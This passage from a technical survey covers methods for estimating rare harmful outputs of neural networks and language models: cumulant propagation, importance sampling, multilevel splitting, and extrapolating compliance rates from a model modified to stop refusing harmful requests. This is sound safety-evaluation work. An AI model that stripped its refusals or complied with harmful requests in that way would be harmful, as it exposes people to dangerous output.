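Matolcsi's biggest worry is that low probability estimation may not work at all. He asks how one could estimate the chance that ChatGPT, given ten random words, writes at least 100 words ending in "I want to kill you". So many unlikely paths lead to that ending that he doesn't see how anyone could add them up. He also points out that ARC's method for language models did worse than importance sampling, which samples from a distribution where the rare event is more common and then corrects for the change.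 But Hilton reports that the method beat ordinary sampling on small trained transformers, and ARC has since beaten sampling on random networks too.

The objection about correlations seems right for any claim about how often a deployed model will fail. It is weaker when the input distribution has a formal definition, as in a board game or a simulation. ARC also suggests attaching a generative model that turns random noise into realistic inputs. The correlations are then in the generator's weights, where an estimator can analyse them. However, the result applies to the inputs the generator produces and may not hold for those of real users.

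### The matching sampling principle

ARC's matching sampling principle is a conjecture about what an estimator could achieve with extra information. Let a network with parameters θ take a context c and a random input x. The goal is to estimate its average output over x. The conjecture is that every architecture has an estimator, and every θ has an explanation π of at most proportional length, such that for any tolerance ε:

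- the estimator takes no longer than a constant times 1/ε² runs of the network;
- its squared error, averaged over contexts, is at most ε² times the average variance of the output, which is what 1/ε² random samples achieve;
- the estimator is mechanistic.

"Mechanistic" has no formal definition. Roughly, a mechanistic estimator derives its estimate from the network's structure, without relying on untested inputs resembling tested ones. Suppose a rough analysis predicts an average output of 0 over 2ⁿ inputs, but the output is 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Without a structural reason for the pattern, the mechanistic estimate must be 100/2ⁿ, while sampling would give 1.

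Contexts prevent a trivial solution in which π just contains the answer. ARC asks for accuracy only on average over contexts because a context could encode an arbitrary computer program, and an explanation written in advance can't cover every program.

In the version meant for practice, an explaining algorithm follows the training run and builds π as the network learns, taking at most a constant multiple of the training time. The accuracy guarantee also averages over the random seeds used in training. The condition refers only to errors and running times, which partly answers Matolcsi's complaint about "what the model knows".

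The conjecture is weak for rare outputs. If an event has probability 10⁻⁹, an estimate from a million samples has a typical error of about 3 × 10⁻⁸, or 30 times the probability itself. An estimate of zero is wrong by only 10⁻⁹, so it easily meets the standard. Zero is good enough whenever the probability is below about one over the number of samples. The conjecture could therefore be true without giving any relative accuracy for such events, so it doesn't conflict with the satisfiability argument.

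ARC expects that an estimator able to match sampling on every network would greatly outperform sampling on trained networks, because they have more structure to exploit. For example, if a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with probability one in a million, an estimator that uses this structure can estimate the joint probability of 10⁻¹⁸ from about three million samples. For rare outputs, this expectation matters more than the matching principle, but there is little evidence for it from trained networks so far.

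The proved results concern random objects. Wu and colleagues prove that their estimator at least matches sampling for wide random networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions. The guarantee holds on average over weights, so Markov's inequality again allows some networks to have much larger errors. Wu and colleagues list trained and adversarially chosen networks as open problems, and expect both to require access to the training or selection process. They suggest separating the weights into a structured part that training selected and a random remainder. ARC also reports an algorithm that matches sampling at estimating what fraction of assignments satisfy a random formula. This is an average-case version of a problem that is hard in the worst case.

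The closest ARC has come to a trained network is a model with one very wide hidden layer of random weights, where training changes only the output weights. ARC doesn't expect its method for random networks to work on this model, because for arbitrary output weights the largest cumulants need not be the low-order ones. ARC's proposed explanation stores tables of coefficients collected during training, but ARC had not yet found an efficient way to combine them when it described this work.

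The estimator also cannot check that its explanation is true. ARC argues that this check is unnecessary because the accuracy guarantee holds on average over training runs. An average guarantee could be enough for a useful estimate, but a certificate has to hold for the network that this particular run produced.

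## How accurately rare outputs can be estimated without a certificate

Researchers can estimate the probability of a rare output even when nobody can prove a bound on it. On random networks, the best method comes within 30% of probabilities near two in a million, using an amount of computation with which sampling would almost never produce the event. On small trained transformers the errors are much larger, often several-fold, and extrapolating a Gaussian tail is barely more accurate than giving the same estimate for every event. Every method relies on an assumption about the unobserved part of the distribution, and a certificate would require a proof of that assumption.

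### Cumulant propagation

Cumulant propagation uses the weights of one network to compute how the distribution of its activations changes from layer to layer when the inputs are Gaussian, without running the network on any input. Wu and colleagues developed the version described here for wide random networks. Its simplest useful form keeps only the mean vector μ and the covariance matrix Σ of each layer's activations.

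The linear step is exact. Multiplying the activations by a weight matrix A turns their mean μ into Aμ and their covariance Σ into AΣAᵀ. The third cumulants form a three-index array, and the step applies A along each index.

The activation step is approximate and treats the values entering the layer as jointly Gaussian with the computed mean and covariance. One-dimensional integrals then give each unit's new mean and variance. The new covariance between two units is roughly the old one times c₁c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are the average slopes of the activation function over the two units' distributions.

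For example, suppose two ReLU units receive values with mean 0, variance 1 and covariance 0.1. Each output has mean 0.399 and variance 0.341. The slope of a ReLU is 0 half the time and 1 half the time, so c₁ = c₂ = ½ and the estimated covariance is 0.025. The exact value is 0.0258.

The slope formula gives a variance of 0.25 instead of 0.341, and this error persists as the network widens because the variances do not shrink. Covariances between different units are typically of order 1/√n, so the terms the formula leaves out of them shrink with width. When Wu and colleagues removed the exact variances and a related adjustment, the method stopped improving with width.

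More accurate versions keep all cumulants up to some order K and expand the activation function in Hermite polynomials. The mean squared error then falls like 1/nᴷ, while the computation grows like nᴷ⁺¹. When K is at least 3, storing the cumulants more compactly reduces this growth to nᴷ.

The guarantee is proved for polynomial activation functions and holds on average over random weights. For a target error ε, the average squared error is at most a constant times ε². The fastest version takes time proportional to n/ε², whereas sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². The target ε must be at least a fixed power of 1/n, and the fastest version also requires ε to be at most of order 1/n.

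This guarantee is also additive. With K = 3, width 256 and a constant of 1, the typical error is n^(−3/2), or 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, so an estimate of zero would satisfy the theorem for any output rarer than that. The theorem also does not cover ReLU or the threshold function that defines a rare event, because neither is a polynomial. Wu and colleagues believe they could extend the proof to general activation functions, but the error would still be additive.

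### A rare-event test on random networks

The experiments give much better results than the theorem guarantees. Wu and colleagues took random networks with four hidden layers of width 256 and replaced the last ReLU with a function that equals 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so its average output is the probability that its input exceeds 3. They ran third-order cumulant propagation, which used about as much arithmetic as 5,695 samples. They then grouped the results by the true probability and divided the root mean squared error in each group by the group's root mean squared probability.

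With 5,695 samples, the smallest observable nonzero frequency is 1.8 × 10⁻⁴. Cumulant propagation estimated probabilities 100 times lower than that with a relative error under 30%. Estimating them from 5,695 samples would give a relative error of about 1,000%, because the estimate would nearly always be zero and occasionally be 100 times too high. Sampling would need about 6.3 million samples to reach 30%.

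Once the probability falls below 1/5,695, the ranking from best to worst is:

1. Cumulant propagation.
2. Sampling to estimate the mean, variance and third cumulant of the value entering the threshold, followed by the same extrapolation that cumulant propagation uses.
3. Sampling to estimate the mean and variance, followed by a Gaussian tail.
4. Always answering zero, which has a relative error of 100%.
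5. Plain sampling.

Cumulant propagation continues to outperform the alternatives down to probabilities of roughly 2 × 10⁻⁸, nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1/5,695. For much rarer events, no method is significantly better than estimating the probability as zero.

In the random-input setting, most of the Gaussian baseline's error came from ignoring the third and higher cumulants, since using propagated means and variances instead of sampled ones made little difference. Symmetric output weights make the skewness exactly zero in the random-weight setting, but nothing forces it to be zero for one fixed ReLU network. At 4.65 standard deviations, where the Gaussian tail probability is 1.7 × 10⁻⁶, a skewness of only 0.05 roughly doubles the probability.

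Certifying the estimate would require bounding the effect of every cumulant the method drops. The bound would have to hold for the given weights, not just on average, and be smaller than the probability itself. The test shows only that the dropped cumulants have a small effect in typical random networks. Training can make particular higher-order cumulants much more important, according to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*.

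The advantage over sampling shrinks with depth, even without training. For ordinary average outputs at width 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the fourth-order versions did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error grows like (L/n)ᴷ for L hidden layers, whereas sampling's error does not grow with depth. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, and ARC notes that its unoptimized code often takes longer to run than sampling.

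The Alignment Research Center (ARC) set up a contest to find better methods, described in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*. Entrants estimate the average final-layer activations of random ReLU networks within a fixed computing budget. AIcrowd, which hosts the contest, scores entries by mean squared error, so the contest does not test relative accuracy on rare events. The networks were 256 units wide and 32 layers deep in the first phase, and 1,024 wide and 16 deep in the second. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) gives 17 October as the second phase's deadline.

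*Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026), by a first-phase entrant, reports a score 4.2 times better than the contest's sampling reference. The method runs every network on the same set of carefully spaced inputs instead of random ones. This helps with averages, but it would give an estimate of zero for any event that none of those inputs triggers.

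### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution, called the proposal, that makes the rare event more common. To correct for this, it weights each occurrence of the event by the input's probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the proposal. The sum of these weights divided by the total number of samples is an unbiased estimate of the event's original probability. Cramér's proof uses the same idea when it reweights the distribution of a sum to centre it at the threshold.

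For the event Z > 6, we can draw from a Gaussian centred at 6, where the event happens half the time. About 690 draws give a relative error of 10%, while ordinary sampling would need about 100 billion.

The estimate can be far too low if the proposal rarely samples part of the event. Suppose the harmful output also occurs when Z < −5, which has probability 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. A Gaussian centred at 6 practically never produces such a value, so the estimate would still be about 10⁻⁹, nearly 300 times too low, and the draws would not reveal the mistake. The estimator is unbiased only because extremely rare runs include one of the missing values and give it an enormous weight.

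A certificate would therefore need a proved limit on the weights over the whole event. With such a limit, standard inequalities for averages of bounded quantities give an upper bound on the event's probability at any chosen confidence level. For Z > 6 alone, the weight never exceeds e^(−18), or 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, so a million draws are enough to bound the probability to within about 2% of its true value with 95% confidence. Proving a limit on the weights is much harder for a language model.

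### Small trained transformers

Wu and Hilton compared importance sampling and extrapolation on three trained transformers with one, two and four layers. They estimated the probability that a particular target token had the highest logit. They used eight input distributions, including hexadecimal strings, Python code and random Spanish tokens, with each token drawn independently. For each model and distribution they chose up to 256 targets with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, measured with 4.3 billion random inputs. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times.

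They scored the estimates with the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio of the true probability to the estimate. The squared difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities also depends only on this ratio, but under uncertainty its expected value is minimized by the wrong estimate. Suppose an estimator considers 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹ equally likely to be the true probability. The chance of the event is then their average, about 5 × 10⁻⁶, and reporting that number minimizes the expected Itakura–Saito loss. The expected squared log difference is instead minimized by 10⁻⁷, which is about 50 times lower. Statisticians call a loss whose expected value is minimized by reporting the average a proper scoring rule.

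Two of the four methods use importance sampling:

- ITGIS keeps the tokens independent but makes a token more likely if, according to the model's gradients, it raises the target's logit.
- MHIS favours whole inputs with a high target logit. It explores them with a random walk that changes one token at a time, so it can find combinations of tokens that matter together.

The other two extrapolate from ordinary samples of the model's internal activations or logits:

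- Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) splits the last activation vector into its component along one direction and the remainder. It pairs every component with every remainder as if the two were independent, so 65,536 samples give 4.3 billion artificial ones.
- Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) measures the mean and standard deviation of the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit, and uses a Gaussian tail for the chance that the gap closes.

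The average losses over the eight distributions were:

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant answer | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

A loss of 1.5 corresponds to an estimate about 4 times too low or 11 times too high, and a loss of 2.5 corresponds to an estimate about 5 times too low or 32 times too high. These losses also understate the methods' error, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's outputs with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. They needed some adjustment because several methods often returned zero, which makes the loss infinite.

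GLD, which uses a Gaussian tail, reduced the loss by only 3% to 5% compared with the best constant estimate, even with four parameters fitted to the true probabilities. In two of the 24 combinations of model and distribution, it was worse than the constant. The models are small and the gap to the highest of 48,000 logits is hard to approximate, so other outputs might be closer to Gaussian. But this is the most direct test on trained transformers, and it gives no reason to trust a Gaussian tail there. Certifying such an estimate would require a bound on the ratio between the true tail and the fitted one, for the particular model and input distribution.

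QLD gains most when the event depends equally on the two parts of the activation vector. An event of probability 10⁻⁹ then takes only about 32,000 samples to detect. But when Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more samples than usual, its accuracy levelled off below that of the importance sampling methods. The remaining error came from the independence assumption. A certificate would need to bound how much more often the two parts combine to produce the event than they would if they were independent.

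For ITGIS, the largest possible weight is easy to compute because it is the product of the largest weights at each token position. But the hexadecimal inputs have 33 tokens, so even a largest weight of 2 at every position allows a total weight of 8.6 billion, which is far too large for a useful bound. For MHIS, the weight depends on the input only through the target's logit. A useful bound would require a proved lower limit on this logit whenever the target has the highest logit, a bound on a normalizing constant, and a proof that the random walk explores the inputs quickly enough.

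Importance sampling did best in these tests, but it works only if it finds inputs that trigger the event. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model computing SHA-256, a cryptographic function with a 256-bit output. Finding an input that produces a chosen output is computationally infeasible, but treating the output as random gives a probability of about 2⁻²⁵⁶. They therefore remain interested in extrapolation, even though it scored worse.

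### Multilevel splitting and the assumed tail

Multilevel splitting reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones. It starts with a population of random points and sets a threshold that a fixed share of them exceed. It discards the rest, copies the survivors and moves the copies at random without letting them fall below the threshold. Repeating this with higher thresholds eventually reaches the event, and the product of the shares estimates its probability. If 40% survive each round, 23 rounds are enough to reach a probability of 10⁻⁹.

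Parulekar and Liu apply this to the last activation vectors of the same three transformers, with 2,000 points at a time. To move the points, their method needs a formula for the distribution of the activations. They transform the activations so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, then model the coordinates as independent Student-t variables with five degrees of freedom. These have much heavier tails than a Gaussian, and each exceeds 6 with probability 9 × 10⁻⁴, nearly a million times the Gaussian probability.

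The choice of tail can greatly affect the accuracy of the estimates. Parulekar and Liu tested 12 target tokens with hexadecimal inputs to the two-layer model and counted how many estimates were at least 1,000 times too low. None were with three degrees of freedom, which gives the heaviest tails, but 8% were with five, 50% with ten and 92% with a Gaussian. The choice made little difference on two other input distributions. Letting the coordinates have large values together also removed the failures at five degrees of freedom, so the assumption of independence was part of the problem.

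Repeating the estimate does not reveal this kind of error. Five repeated runs per token usually gave estimates within about 25% of each other, but all five could be wrong by a factor of 1,000. Diagnostics of the random moves looked normal even for estimates that were far too low.

Whether splitting or QLD does better depends on how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates. With a loss that treats overestimates and underestimates equally, splitting had an average loss of 17 on the one-layer model and QLD had 67. With a finite version of the Itakura–Saito loss, QLD had 7.9 and splitting had 670, because QLD tends to overestimate and splitting sometimes underestimates badly. The two importance sampling methods did worse than both under either loss, because they often returned zero and Parulekar and Liu did not adjust their outputs. Parulekar and Liu also corrected a bug in QLD that had worsened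 its earlier scores.

Parulekar and Liu's benchmark is uncertain for the rarest events. At a probability of 10⁻⁹, the 4.3 billion reference samples contain only about four occurrences, so the benchmark value has a relative error of about 48%. When they kept only targets with at least 20 or 50 occurrences, splitting no longer beat QLD consistently under the symmetric loss.

They describe their method as risk estimation, not certification. A certificate would need a proof that the fitted distribution does not give too little probability to the region of activation space where the event occurs. The proof would have to connect this continuous distribution to the real activations, which come from a finite set of token sequences. It would also have to bound the error from moving the points for only a finite number of steps.

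### Random responses to one prompt

Chatbots usually choose tokens at random, so a single prompt can, rarely, lead to a harmful response. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of such a response by importance sampling. They sample from a less safe version of the model, which they make by altering its internal activations as it writes. They report needing 5% as many samples as ordinary sampling.

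The weights are easy to compute because both models give the exact probability of any response, but coverage is again difficult. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes how a proposal can produce harmful responses more often and still give a worse estimate, if it rarely produces the kinds that are most likely under the original model.

A standard safeguard is to draw a tenth of the samples from the original model. No weight can then exceed 10, and the estimate comes with a valid confidence bound. But only the samples from the original model can detect harms that the proposal never produces. A million samples could therefore miss harms with a total probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁵, ten times more than if all million came from the original model. Certifying a smaller probability would require proving that the proposal covers every kind of harmful response.

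*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses a form of splitting that needs only the original model, with no separate proposal. As responses grow, the method periodically shifts sampling towards the partial responses that look most likely to end in harm. A single run can still miss a harmful response that begins innocently. A certificate would need an upper bound on how often the neglected partial responses lead to harm.

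### Extrapolating from a less safe model

Some methods measure failures where they are common and extrapolate to where they are rare. Jones and colleagues, for example, use extreme value theory to predict how the highest risk among a model's queries will grow from a small evaluation to deployment. Certifying such a forecast would require proving that the tail keeps the same shape beyond the data.

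In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri (2026) estimate how often Qwen 3 4B, a small open language model, complies with a harmful request. At each token, they mix its logits with those of a version modified to stop refusing requests. The original's share is α, so α = 0 gives the modified model and α = 1 the original. They measure the compliance rate at values of α where compliance is common. The logarithm of this rate falls roughly in a straight line as α increases, and they extend the line to α = 1 to estimate the original model's rate.

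They tested this on harmful prompts that the original model never complied with in 100 responses. They tried to separate prompts with at least one compliant response in 100,000 from those with none. Their method was as accurate as ordinary sampling while using up to 30 times fewer responses, and it also beat importance sampling. But this accuracy score measures only how well a method ranks the prompts, so it would be the same if every estimate were 1,000 times too low.

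Pernice and Aranguri warn that the straight line is an empirical pattern and may fail elsewhere. For one fixed response, the logarithm of its probability is a concave function of α, so extending a line through two exact points gives an upper bound. But the compliance rate sums the probabilities of many responses, and the logarithm of that sum can curve the other way, so the bound may not hold for it.

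Suppose that most compliant responses have a total probability of 10^(−8α), while one unusual kind has a probability of 10⁻⁵ at every α. With 100 responses at each setting, one can measure rates only down to about 1%, and the unusual kind is too rare to show up. Extrapolating the line to the original model then gives 10⁻⁸, a thousand times lower than the true rate of about 10⁻⁵. A certificate would require proving that no such slowly declining kind of response exists.
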